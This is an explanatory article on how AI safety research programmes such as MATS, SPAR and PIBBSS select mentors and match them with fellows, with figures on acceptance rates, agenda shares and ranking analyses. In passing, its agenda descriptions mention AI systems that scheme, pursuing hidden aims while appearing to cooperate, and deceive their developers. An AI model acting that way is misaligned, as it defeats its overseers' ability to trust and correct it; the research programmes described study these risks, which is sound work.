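# How mentors shape which alignment agendas newcomers take up, and the research lineages that result

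## How newcomers to alignment research are matched with mentors

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to keep people in control of systems that do not. The field is small and young, and newcomers usually enter it through a short apprenticeship, spending about three months on a research project under a more experienced mentor. The mentor usually supplies the problem, the methods and a view about why the problem matters. Some newcomers later supervise others, so problems and assumptions can pass along a chain of researchers, or lineage, as they do from professors to doctoral students in older sciences.

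In such a pair, the senior researcher is called the mentor and the newcomer is called the fellow. The mentor supervises the project for a set period. (MATS, the largest full-time programme, called its fellows "scholars" until recently, and some of its mentors still do.) An agenda is a line of research, defined by the problem it addresses, the methods it uses and the reason its results should make AI safer. A stream is one mentor or mentor team within a programme, with its own agenda and fellows.

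Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability*, an entry in a yearly survey of the field, has all of these parts. The problem is safety trouble that researchers can already study, such as a model with hidden goals. The methods are light tools for reading and adjusting a model's internal state, and the hoped-for benefit is that such tools could soon help to monitor and control real systems. Other agendas look quite different:

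- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what an agent is and on when people could justifiably trust an artificial one.
- Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly.
- Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it.
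- Dangerous-capability evaluations are tests of whether a model could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone to make a biological weapon or by carrying out long tasks on its own.
- Model organisms of misalignment are AI models in which researchers deliberately produce a fault, such as deception, so that they can study it under controlled conditions.

These agendas require different skills. An agent foundations mentor at MATS tells applicants that fit is "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill", while a stream on AI control (the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its operators) asks for solid Python. Someone who has spent a year on proofs can't quickly switch to large experiments, or the reverse, which is one reason to think a first placement might shape a newcomer's work after it ends.

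### Why entry runs through short programmes

A doctorate is the older route into research. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that a PhD is excellent preparation for leading one's own research direction and supervising juniors on it, but concedes that someone who mainly wants to become a strong experimenter will learn faster as an engineer on a good team. Short programmes suit people with that second goal. They are also open to people whom a doctoral programme would be slow to reach, such as mid-career programmers, and anyone who turns out to dislike the work loses only a few months.

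Newcomers often combine these routes. MATS advises would-be applicants to gain experience through other programmes, independent projects, or a master's or PhD under a strong supervisor. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide, places part-time unpaid programmes before full-time paid ones and warns that a newcomer will probably need to do several part-time ones in a row. A fellow who reaches a selective programme may therefore already have had one or two mentors, which makes it harder to attribute the fellow's views to any one mentor.

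Newcomers usually start with SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which is part-time and remote. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 three-month projects, typically at 5 to 20 hours a week, with no research experience required. The *Roadmap* puts the chance of getting in at about 20% for people who applied to three to five projects. On its website, SPAR invites mentors to "advance your research agenda" with the help of promising newcomers, and it looks for mentors with roughly the experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow.

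AI Safety Camp, also online and three months long, forms teams around proposed projects. Anyone with some research experience can propose one, and completing MATS, PIBBSS or an earlier camp is enough to qualify as a project lead. The organisers help to improve the plan, and the lead then picks a team from the applicants. The camp welcomes projects that aim to stop or pause AI development. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, a funding appeal from early 2026, Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, cites the camp's often neglected research and policy directions as a reason to fund it.

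The PIBBSS fellowship recruits from outside computer science. It takes about 20 people at a time, mostly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy, and gives each a dedicated mentor for about three months. Applicants don't need a project in mind, because they develop one and find a mentor over several rounds of interviews. The fellowship has had more than 73 alumni since 2022. Its parent organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship is still called PIBBSS.

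AI companies run their own fellowships. At Anthropic, which has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, researchers pitch projects and fellows choose among them, then spend four months on the work. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time. The *Roadmap* reports 32 participants from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025. OpenAI (2026) is running a pilot fellowship from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. Its published priority areas include robustness and the oversight of AI agents, and it expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors but have no access to the company's internal systems.

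### One fellow's path through MATS

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) publishes the most detail about how it matches newcomers with mentors. It takes applicants in cohorts, one of which starts on January 19, 2027.

In late August the applicant filled in the general MATS application and chose one or more of seven tracks, broad areas such as Empirical, Theory, or Policy & Governance. The form took a few hours. According to MATS, it includes two long written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test, and applicants name two referees. She chose the Empirical track, so in September, before any mentor had read her application, she also took one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill. The coding test alone takes three to five hours.

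She chose streams only after that. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* sets no cap on how many a person may apply to and compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. She answered each stream's questions, which usually call for short answers, though some streams want a research proposal, and she ranked the streams by preference. Through October the mentors read the applications to their own streams, often held interviews or set work tests, and ranked the applicants. A final matching step combined both sets of rankings and produced a single offer in November. About 4–7% of applicants receive an offer.

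Earlier applicants could have more choice at the last step. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who had 40 mentors to apply to in 2024, interviewed with twelve and was accepted by five, which was unusual even then. Under the present rules, our engineer has only one stream to accept or decline, and she influences which one it is by ranking the streams earlier.

The MATS programme lasts twelve weeks at 40 hours a week, in Berkeley or London. It pays fellows a stipend of $19,200 and covers their housing and computing costs. A fellow can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, and will probably also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps keep the project moving. Some mentors give much more time, but when contact stays near the minimum, the choice of project probably shapes a fellow's work more than the conversations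 do.

Who chooses a fellow's project varies widely between streams. In the listings for MATS's *Autumn 2026* cohort, the mentors of a cybersecurity stream assign the direction and leave fellows "significant tactical freedom". The mentors of a stream on scheming, meaning AI systems that pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, confine every project to a research programme they have already published. Two biosecurity streams offer a short list to choose from. In the Anthropic stream, researchers first pitch ideas in a session. Fellows try some out for about a week and state their preferences, then begin work on their assigned projects in week two. Another biosecurity mentor gives fellows the most freedom, letting them devise a project within or near themes the mentor has set, subject to the mentor's agreement.

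Midway through, fellows traditionally submit a research plan, and at the end they present their results at a symposium. Our engineer can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which requires a strong project and her mentor's endorsement. Reviewers also assess her research plan and final presentation without knowing whose they are. MATS accepts about 80% of extension applicants. In a January 2026 post, MATS said that roughly 75% of all fellows continue; if both figures describe the same cohorts, more than nine fellows in ten apply. According to the same post, extensions make up about 60% of the total time that fellows spend in MATS, so most of that time depends on a mentor's approval and comes after the initial twelve weeks. MATS has also launched a residency of 6 to 24 months for people with longer plans.

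MATS has grown quickly. The summer 2026 cohort, its largest so far, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021. MATS announcements put the total around the start of 2026 at either 446 or "over 500", so some of the apparent growth may come from a change in counting. MATS moved to three intakes a year with the autumn cohort. Fellows are spread very unevenly among mentors. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability stream, has worked with about 60 of them.

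### Where an agenda becomes fixed

A fellow's agenda can become fixed at three points in this process. First, the programme's choice of mentors determines which agendas fellows can learn there. Matching then determines which of those agendas a particular fellow works on. Mentors and applicants rank each other, so a matched pair may already think alike when they start. Finally, during the work, the mentor's choice of project, advice and judgement on an extension can strengthen the fellow's commitment to the agenda, though the fellow may also come to doubt it and leave it.

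The result of a match is hard to predict, as two early MATS fellows show. Both worked under Evan Hubinger, a researcher known for his work on deceptive AI. Johannes Treutlein describes MATS as a "matchmaker" that got him involved in Hubinger's projects. He co-authored a paper with Hubinger, began a PhD and has worked on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic since 2024. Jesse Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training while he was in Hubinger's stream. He later helped start a new agenda, developmental interpretability, and now runs Timaeus, an organisation that pursues it. Treutlein stayed closer to Hubinger's work, but Hubinger didn't necessarily influence him more. Treutlein may have wanted to do that kind of work before he applied, and Hoogland might never have found his own subject without the months in Hubinger's stream. Both accounts also come from a page that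 MATS uses to recruit applicants.

How far does a first mentor determine what a newcomer works on years later, and how much of their agreement existed before they met? If fellows mostly stay in the research area where a programme places them, the few people who admit and rank them have a large say in which approaches to AI safety the field will still be pursuing in ten years, but they have much less say if fellows change areas freely.

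Direct evidence on how mentors shape newcomers' choice of agenda is scarce. Most of it comes from the programmes themselves, which count papers, citations and jobs because they need those figures for recruiting and fundraising. The best-known figure is that 75% of MATS alumni from before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. It doesn't distinguish fellows who stayed with the subject they trained in from those who changed, for example from agent foundations to capability evaluations.

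## How the choice of mentors decides which agendas can be learned

By the time newcomers apply, a programme has usually chosen most of its mentors, and therefore most of its agendas, and estimated how many fellows each mentor can take. These decisions largely determine how many people will spend the next few months on interpretability, for example, and how many on agent foundations, regardless of who applies.

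In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues acknowledge that MATS had until then focused on technical research to the exclusion of AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. They planned to add at least two governance mentors in summer 2024, and MATS ended up with at least four. This gave newcomers a choice of mentors in a field where they had almost none at MATS in 2023. For the following winter, 15 people applied to mentor in governance and strategy.

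### How MATS picks its mentors

In winter 2023-24 the MATS executive chose the mentors itself, 23 of them, covering ten agendas. As Rocket and colleagues explain, it considered how much an agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, whether it could open up a new approach if the current ones failed, and what the mentor would do without MATS's support. The executive then allocated fellows according to where one more would add the most value. An experienced mentor's fourth fellow might add more than a less experienced mentor's first, but an eighth might add less.

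Rocket and colleagues worried that choosing too many mentors of one kind could steer the field without anyone intending it, since a cohort had about 60 fellows and the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. Funders also had some influence, because the size of a cohort depended partly on how much they liked its mentors.

By the next winter MATS had brought in outside advisors, under an arrangement it calls a "chain of trust". MATS selects advisors, the advisors select mentors, the mentors select fellows, and the fellows often select their projects, with MATS staff overseeing every step. This is meant to let staff make reasonable decisions without being experts in every branch of AI safety. For winter 2024-25, 87 prospective mentors asked for about 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have 80 places.

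MATS listed about 100 possible advisors, cut the list to about 30 and invited them. Twelve were available. They came from safety non-profits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmaking organisations. Most worked in more than one field. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability and one on agent foundations.

Advisors scored prospective mentors from 1 to 10 and could suggest how many fellows each should have. They mostly reviewed applicants in their own areas. The median application had four reviewers, and all but one had at least three.

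MATS generally accepted anyone with an average score of 7 or more. It also accepted some people between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected that its advisors, as a group, had biases. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' scores. It sometimes made exceptions, accepting one late candidate because they were very prominent in the field. Some mentors then took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, so it gave places to other mentors and drew on a waiting list. The final cohort had 77 fellows.

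This procedure favors agendas that the advisors already regard well. Mentors with those agendas clear the cutoff of 7, while mentors with less popular ones may need MATS staff to select them from the middle band. Only one advisor specialized in agent foundations, and nearly every application had at least three reviewers, so most of an agent foundations mentor's scores would have come from people who worked on something else. Outsiders can't tell whether this hurt anyone's chances because MATS doesn't publish individual scores.

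### Which tracks gained and lost

MATS grouped mentors into five tracks that winter. The "Agency" track covered agent foundations, cooperative AI and related work on how agents behave and how to align them with one another.

| Track | Prospective mentors | Accepted mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) |
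| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) |
| Governance | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) |
| Agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) |

Interpretability lost the most when MATS selected mentors. MATS accepted about 29% of prospective interpretability mentors, compared with 61% in oversight and control and 57% in evaluations. The allocation of fellows partly offset this, because interpretability mentors got 2.6 fellows each on average, compared with 1.7 for agency mentors and 1.3 for governance mentors. Interpretability therefore ended up with slightly more fellows than evaluations, despite having one fewer mentor.

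The table gives little support for the idea that advisors simply favoured their own fields. Control and interpretability had equal numbers of advisors, but mentors in the two areas fared very differently. A more likely explanation for interpretability's losses is that MATS had already decided it had too much interpretability.

### Whether outsiders can check the advisors

MATS at first published totals for its advisors' fields and types of employer, but not their names. A commenter on MATS's account objected that these totals gave too little information for anyone to audit the chain independently, and asked for names. MATS replied that it had promised its advisors confidentiality, and that people judge more honestly when they don't have to fear reprisals, as in anonymous peer review. The commenter answered that science had mostly managed without anonymous review until recently, and suggested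 letting advisors choose whether to be named.

MATS later named ten of the twelve advisors; the other two asked it not to. The ten include Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, who had both been MATS mentors the previous winter, so people who teach in the programme also help decide who else may teach there. All ten advised again for summer 2025. MATS named five new advisors for that cohort, and two of them, Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, had also been mentors.

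Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any rating they gave themselves. These rules address the obvious conflicts, but a conflict about an agenda is much harder to declare. An interpretability researcher who scores another one highly may be biased or may just know the work best. MATS is probably right that confidential scores are more candid, but a rejected mentor who knows only the advisors' names can't find out whether they disliked the agenda, the proposed projects or the person.

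### The falling acceptance rate for mentors

These judgements matter more now. In summer 2022 MATS accepted every prospective mentor, so its range of agendas depended on who was willing to mentor. It accepted 38 of 87 prospective mentors (44%) for winter 2024-25, roughly half of 115 for summer 2025, and 27% for winter 2026. The acceptance rate for fellows fell even further, from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

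A mentor rejected by MATS can mentor for another programme. Some mentors told MATS in winter 2023-24 that they would otherwise have done so, and SPAR takes on far more projects than MATS has streams. Some other programmes exist to teach agendas that the large ones leave out. But a part-time project elsewhere doesn't replace a full-time place at MATS, so a rejection by MATS probably means that fewer people are trained in the mentor's agenda, even if the mentor finds fellows through another programme.

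### The decision to reduce interpretability

Interpretability accounted for 44% of fellows' research in winter 2023-24. Nanda supervised 10 of the 63 fellows. If 44% of the cohort, or about 28 people, worked on interpretability, more than a third of them were in his stream.

Rocket and colleagues judged that mechanistic interpretability in particular, which featured in 37% of fellows' talks, was over-represented. They intended to shift places towards evaluations, scalable oversight and control. The plan for summer 2024 cut interpretability to 35% and raised oversight and control from 17% to 27%, but evaluations fell from 18% to 17%.

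The effective number of agendas gives a rough measure of how much this would have spread fellows out. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of fellows in each agenda, the number is

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … ).

Four agendas with a quarter of the fellows each give N = 4. If one agenda has nearly everybody, N is close to 1. The published shares leave 21% of research unaccounted for in both cohorts, and the simplest treatment counts this remainder as one category:

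- Winter 2023-24: 0.44² + 0.18² + 0.17² + 0.21² = 0.299, so N is about 3.3.
- Summer 2024, as planned: 0.35² + 0.17² + 0.27² + 0.21² = 0.268, so N is about 3.7.

The plan would thus have added the equivalent of about 0.4 agendas. MATS continued in the same direction, and by winter 2024-25 interpretability was down to 23% of fellows. Grouping governance and agency into one remainder category gives an N of about 3.9, out of a maximum of 4 for four categories.

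For the winter 2024-25 cohort, N over all five tracks was 4.8 for the prospective mentors, 4.7 for the accepted ones and 4.4 for the fellows. Choosing the mentors changed which tracks were large but hardly changed how evenly mentors were spread across them. The spread became less even when MATS divided the places among the mentors, because governance and agency mentors got so few fellows each.

N depends heavily on how one divides research into agendas. If the 21% remainder had been split into three equal agendas instead of counted as one, N would have gone from 3.7 to 4.2 rather than from 3.3 to 3.7. N also doesn't reflect how similar the agendas are. Two categories count as two even if both consist of experiments on the same language models and rest on the same assumptions about how AI will develop.

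Small agendas also have little effect on N. If an agenda with 2% of fellows had closed in summer 2024 and those fellows had moved to something else within the remainder, N would have fallen by only about 0.1, even though newcomers could no longer have learned that agenda at MATS. A rising N is therefore good evidence that the biggest agenda has become less dominant, but poor evidence that the rare ones are safe from closing.

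### What the 2026 streams offer

Those shares cannot simply be extended to the present, because MATS has since redrawn its tracks. The largest track, Empirical, groups streams by method, so it combines interpretability, control, evaluations and several other agendas that all involve machine-learning experiments.

Counting streams gives a rough current picture. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 56 different streams, many of them in more than one track:

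| Track | Streams listed |
|---|---|
| Empirical | 34 |
| Policy and governance | 11 |
| Biosecurity | 9 |
| Theory | 6 |
| Founding and field-building | 6 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 4 |
| Systems security | 4 |

About six streams in ten are therefore at least partly empirical. Four of the six theory streams are also listed under Empirical, and only those of Richard Ngo and the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, are purely theory. Biosecurity has grown fastest. MATS first ran that track in autumn 2026, and by the next cohort it had more streams than Theory. These counts don't measure how many fellows are in each track, though, and the Anthropic stream alone has many mentors.

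Within empirical work, interpretability no longer has the most streams. In May 2026 MATS (2026) analysed how it had selected its summer cohort. One part, *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, sorts the empirical streams into 13 on control and oversight, 11 on dangerous-capability evaluations and 8 on interpretability, with a few others. (One stream counts twice, and Nanda's is missing because he selects fellows separately.)

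An agenda can still lose its place from one cohort to the next. In summer 2026 MATS offered a stream in agent foundations under Abram Demski, but the stream is not on the January list. A lack of suitable applicants probably wasn't the reason, since Demski ranked 13 people as acceptable and only one of the 25 streams compared in MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* ranked more. He may have been busy, but the reason makes no difference to a newcomer who wanted to learn from him.

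MATS also changed how it screened applicants for the summer cohort. Each stream had previously reviewed its own applicants, but MATS now scored them centrally and let about the top 600 on the empirical score apply to streams. Mathematics made up only 7% of that score, yet mathematical skill predicted the interpretability mentors' rankings better than anything else in it. The score may well have removed some applicants whom those mentors would have liked to consider. MATS calls the common score a compromise and suggests giving each family of streams its own advisory score.

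### Whether mentors follow applicants' interests or lead them

The choice of mentors matters partly because MATS doesn't just supply what applicants already want. In 2024, it cut interpretability even though that was the most popular area among both applicants and prospective mentors.

Interpretability was still in demand two years later. In summer 2026, according to MATS's cluster analysis, 604 people applied to the eight interpretability streams, or about 76 per stream, compared with 64 for capability evaluations and 48 for control and oversight. If newcomers' interests quickly followed the supply of mentors, interpretability should have lost more of its appeal by then. But newcomers also meet interpretability in papers, courses and other programmes, so we can't tell from these figures what effect MATS's own cut had.

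Theory looks similarly short of mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records that 687 of 2,203 applicants (31%) selected the Theory track that summer. Theory has 11% of the streams for January. The comparison is loose because it spans two cohorts and applicants could select several tracks. Many would presumably have been happy with an experimental project too.

Mentors have much of their power because many applicants are open to more than one agenda. Of 1,059 people at the stage where applicants choose streams, 604 applied to interpretability streams and 699 to capability-evaluation streams, so at least 244 applied to both. These people could have ended up in either agenda, depending on which mentors had places and picked them.

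Fellows' final placements suggest the same thing. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* covers 108 people who accepted offers, 90 of whom had ranked the stream they joined. Forty of them got their first choice. MATS reasonably takes the results as a sign that matching works, since most people got a stream near the top of their list, but 24 of the 90, more than a quarter, joined one they had ranked fourth or lower. Some of those 24 will still have worked on the agenda they preferred, because fellows ranked streams rather than agendas.

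Within a single cohort, mentors mostly lead and applicants adapt. Over several years, cause and effect are harder to separate, because applicants' interests come partly from earlier mentors and their published research, while MATS chooses mentors from whichever researchers volunteer. Governance is the best hint that a programme can start this process itself, since 15 prospective mentors came forward within a year of MATS deciding to support the subject. But MATS was responding to a growing belief in the field that governance mattered, so some of those mentors might have found fellows anyway. Asking applicants about their interests before and after they see the list of streams would show how much the list changes what they want.

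## Mentors choosing mentees who share their assumptions

Once a programme has fixed its streams, mentors rank the applicants to each one and may prefer those who already share their assumptions. People's general tendency to pair with others who resemble them is called homophily, and here it makes it harder to tell how much mentoring changes anyone's mind. When a fellow leaves an interpretability project convinced that interpretability matters, part of that conviction may be due to selection, meaning that the fellow and the mentor already agreed when they chose each other. The rest is due to influence, meaning that the mentoring produced it.

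### What a mentor can select for

A mentor might choose someone for any of four reasons:

- Ability: the applicant designs clean experiments, writes good code or proves theorems.
- Experience in the mentor's methods, which saves weeks of learning.
- Agreement about which AI risks matter most, for instance that AI systems deceiving their developers are a greater danger than AI-written propaganda.
- Agreement with the agenda itself, meaning the belief that this line of work will reduce those risks.

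Mentors select on belief only when they choose mentees for agreeing with them about risks or for agreeing with their agenda. Choosing for ability or experience can also produce pairs who think alike, but as a side effect.

Suppose an engineer applies to a stream that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. She has published two interpretability papers and fears deceptive AI as much as the mentor does, but she now thinks reverse-engineering will never be complete enough to rule out deception. If the mentor rejects her in favor of a less able applicant who believes in the work, he is selecting for agreement with his agenda. Another able applicant might think the agenda is excellent for finding ordinary software faults but regard deceptive AI as science fiction. If the mentor rejects that applicant for his opinion of deceptive AI, he is selecting for agreement about risk.

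Someone who thinks an agenda is mistaken will usually apply to a different stream, so a mentor who never asks about beliefs can still end up with fellows who share them. When a sceptic does apply, the disagreement can look like a lack of ability. In MATS's *AI Interpretability*, a page of mentor descriptions from about 2024, Lee Sharkey asks applicants for a project proposal. He expects that devising an original one will neither help nor hurt on balance, because it shows independence but most people are worse than he is at devising directions he in particular finds interesting. Sharkey is unusually frank about this, but the problem must be common. Our engineer's proposal might fail because it is poor or because it addresses a question the mentor doesn't care about, and the mentor could easily mistake one for the other.

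### What mentors and tracks ask for

The interpretability mentors on the same page have quite different criteria. Neel Nanda lists skills such as scepticism about one's own results and a willingness to run experiments, and requires no earlier interpretability work. He also lists "shared research taste", meaning excitement about the same research questions, but advises applicants not to optimise for it. Nina Panickssery, a researcher at Anthropic, asks mainly for experience, including some with language-model interpretability, and is flexible about the project. Sharkey considers whether an applicant's interests fit a well-developed theory of impact, an account of how the research would reduce risk. An applicant could have a well-developed theory that differs from his, so this needn't be a test of agreement.

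MATS itself openly selects for concern about risk. It calls mission alignment "highly important" for the Empirical track, where it expects fellows to explain why a piece of work reduces the danger from advanced AI, not just whether it would make a successful paper. It also tells applicants that they should already know the main models of AI risk, though it doesn't require experience in the field.

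Applicants are less commonly required to agree with an agenda. MATS's Theory track is based on the assumption that experiments on current systems won't settle some of the hardest problems in alignment, but it asks applicants mainly for mathematical maturity, independence and clear writing. Someone who doubted the assumption could meet all these requirements.

Two streams in the Strategy and Forecasting track differ widely in how much they select for shared assumptions. One, on how AI could leave ordinary people without economic power, expects fellows to bring "inner conviction" about a starting point within its themes, and its mentors must approve each project. The other studies how power would work in a world where machines compete with people. According to MATS, its ideal candidate might resemble Robin Hanson or David Friedman, two economists with wide historical interests. Hanson has argued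 for years against the idea that a single AI system could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, so this stream doesn't seem to be looking for people with the field's standard opinions.

### Agreement about risks in the 2026 applications

Rankings are better evidence than published criteria, since a mentor may care about things that a stream description leaves out. For summer 2026, MATS asked applicants to put a set of AI risks in order and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. That ordering was the same for every applicant and was not any one mentor's. The score therefore measures agreement with the programme's view of which risks matter. It only indirectly measures agreement with the mentor who read the application, and it doesn't measure agreement with an agenda.

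MATS compared these scores with the streams' decisions in May 2026. The analysis has no named author, and some of its written takeaways contradict its tables. One takeaway is that control and oversight streams strongly penalise mathematical skill, but the estimate in the table is slightly positive. The figures below come from the tables.

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* gives the main result, dividing about 2,200 applicants into fifths by score. An applicant counts as "ranked" if at least one stream ranked them. An applicant counts as "engaged" if a stream ranked them, interviewed them or invited them to a work test, or if they received a take-home test for the large stream led by Anthropic, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* The last column is the ranked share divided by the engaged share.

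| Risk-ranking score | Average score | Engaged | Ranked | Ranked, of those engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% | 29% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% | 32% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% | 49% |

Streams ranked applicants in the highest fifth for agreement four times as often as those in the lowest. Still, about 85% of the highest fifth went unranked, and roughly 40 of the 189 ranked applicants came from the two lowest fifths.

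In the table, the chance that a stream engages with an applicant doubles between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring fifths, and an engaged applicant's chance of being ranked also doubles. About half of the gap therefore appeared after a stream had engaged with the applicant. MATS concludes that most of it arose before streams reviewed anyone, because low scorers tended to fail the earlier screening, but the table doesn't support this.

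A second measure, the AUC, also suggests that the screening explains only part of it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The risk-ranking score had an AUC of 0.646 among all applicants and 0.612 among the 791 empirical applicants who had reached the streams. If the screening explained most of it, the second figure should have been much closer to 0.5.

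Mentors weren't necessarily responding to beliefs, though. People who have read a lot about AI safety probably know how the field usually orders the risks, and they may also write better applications. In MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, a composite score of research, technical and soft skills had an AUC of 0.678 among the same 791 people. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the risk-ranking score raised the AUC to 0.705. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.006 to +0.062, so agreement about risks may have helped a little beyond ability and experience, or not at all.

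Simple exposure to the field doesn't explain the result well either. The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants listed hardly predicted ranking (AUC 0.525), and the time they had spent on AI safety predicted it only somewhat better (0.597). Both measures are crude, because the count doesn't distinguish one substantial programme from several superficial ones, and the time spent doesn't show how deeply someone was involved.

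A referee from inside the field made a larger difference. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of everyone else. Some of the gap is because applicants who dropped out early often hadn't named any referees. Leaving out the 412 applicants with no recorded referee raises the second figure to about 8.9%, still less than half the first. A referee in the field might vouch for an applicant's skill or convictions, and has probably often been their mentor. When that is so, one mentor's judgement helps decide whom the next mentor chooses.

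MATS admits some people with little interest in the risks of AI, however it selects them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, has complained that half of the people at the end of a MATS cohort couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence. A fellow who took part in two cohorts thought this was sadly somewhat true, but found that most of the others were very concerned. Neither had surveyed fellows' beliefs, but they wouldn't have formed that impression if MATS strictly filtered applicants by their beliefs about risk.

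### How experience can stand in for agreement

Experience had a fixed place in the 2026 process before any mentor read an application. For the empirical track, MATS computed

composite = 0.50 × m × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S,

where R is research skills, T is technical execution, S is soft skills and m is a discount for relevance. The discount was 1.0 for experience directly related to the streams an applicant wanted, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. The composite runs from 0 to 4. A biologist with top marks for everything but only distant experience would get 0.50 × 0.60 × 4 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 4 = 3.2. An interpretability researcher with the same technical and soft skills would reach 3.2 with a research mark of only 2.4.

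MATS set these discounts by judgement and checked them afterwards. In MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, none of the alternative sets of discounts tested improved the prediction of streams' rankings by more than 0.01 in AUC. But a discount can match mentors' preferences without identifying better researchers. MATS also tried only values between 0.4 and 0.7 for distant experience, so it did not test removing the discount.

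Different families of streams then looked for different skills. MATS estimated how much each skill changed an applicant's odds of being ranked within a family. A mathematics score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds by about 3.2 for interpretability streams, 1.2 for control and oversight, and 0.9 for dangerous-capability evaluations. Software engineering and soft skills each multiplied the odds by about 1.6 for control and oversight, but soft skills lowered the odds for dangerous-capability evaluations, multiplying them by about 0.65. These estimates are rough because each family ranked only 41 to 60 people and many applicants lacked complete scores.

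When mentors choose mentees for their experience, a mathematician is more likely to end up in interpretability and a software engineer in control, even if no mentor asks what they believe. People often come to value the kind of work they are good at, and someone who has already spent a year on interpretability probably thought it worthwhile to begin with. Choosing for experience can therefore produce much of the agreement that a mentor might otherwise select for directly.

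The applicant who interviewed with twelve MATS mentors in 2024 thought the mentors were most interested in two of the applicant's earlier projects, a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from models and some tests of how well models act on their own. The mentors asked little about a survey paper on AI deception, and none asked why the applicant wanted to join their stream. They mostly wanted to discuss research ideas, which tests ability but can also reveal whether an applicant finds the same questions interesting. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's interests counted for much more than other experience. This is one person's account, and several of the interviews lasted only 15 to 30 minutes.

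Nanda's stream shows that mentors don't have to select for experience. He reports that five of his eight fellows in one 2025 cohort had done hardly any interpretability before. Over four cohorts, his fellows included undergraduates, former software engineers, a neuroscientist and two quantitative traders.

However, his figure is little help in judging whether mentees are selected for their beliefs, because people from very different backgrounds can still agree about which research is worth doing. Applicants to Nanda's stream spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice, which few people would do if they thought interpretability was a dead end. Around 32 of them go on to a five-week online phase, and about eight then join him for the main programme. Nanda also says he is more excited by applications that match his current interests, which have shifted away from complete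 reverse-engineering towards finding practical uses for interpretability.

Applicants' own preferences add to the selection effect. MATS found that in summer 2026, 37% of those who accepted places joined their first-choice stream and 61% joined one of their top three. If a fellow who got their first choice later agrees with the mentor, it's hard to attribute the agreement to the mentoring. Fellows who joined a stream low on their list would be a better test of the mentor's influence, provided the stream's agenda differed from those they preferred.

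### Whether mentors should select for agreement

In 2023, MATS staff argued for filtering applicants by motivation, while answering critics who thought such programmes were growing the field too fast. MATS offers a fairly easy way to get mentoring from scientists at leading AI companies, so it may attract applicants who want a career in AI but care little about its dangers. Training them could speed up capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. The staff therefore had no plans to relax their selection for people motivated by existential risk. One commenter replied that anyone looking for money or status already knew to enter AI, so turning these people away would change little.

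An estimate in MATS's argument also weakens the case for a strict filter. The staff thought that one more median fellow working on safety would offset the harm from five to ten more median capabilities researchers, many of whom they thought were doing pointless work. If that is right, a cohort would do more good than harm even if four in five of its fellows went into capabilities research. But this assumes that those fellows would be median capabilities researchers, and a former fellow who joins a leading company's research team will probably advance capabilities more than the median researcher does.

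Agreement can also save time. Meetings take an hour a week, so a fellow who spends three of them disputing the project's premise has used a quarter of the supervision in the main programme. Motivation matters too. Sharkey writes that mentoring works best when fellows are driven to pursue their project, but he takes this as a reason for fellows to choose their own direction, which is different from looking for people who already believe in his.

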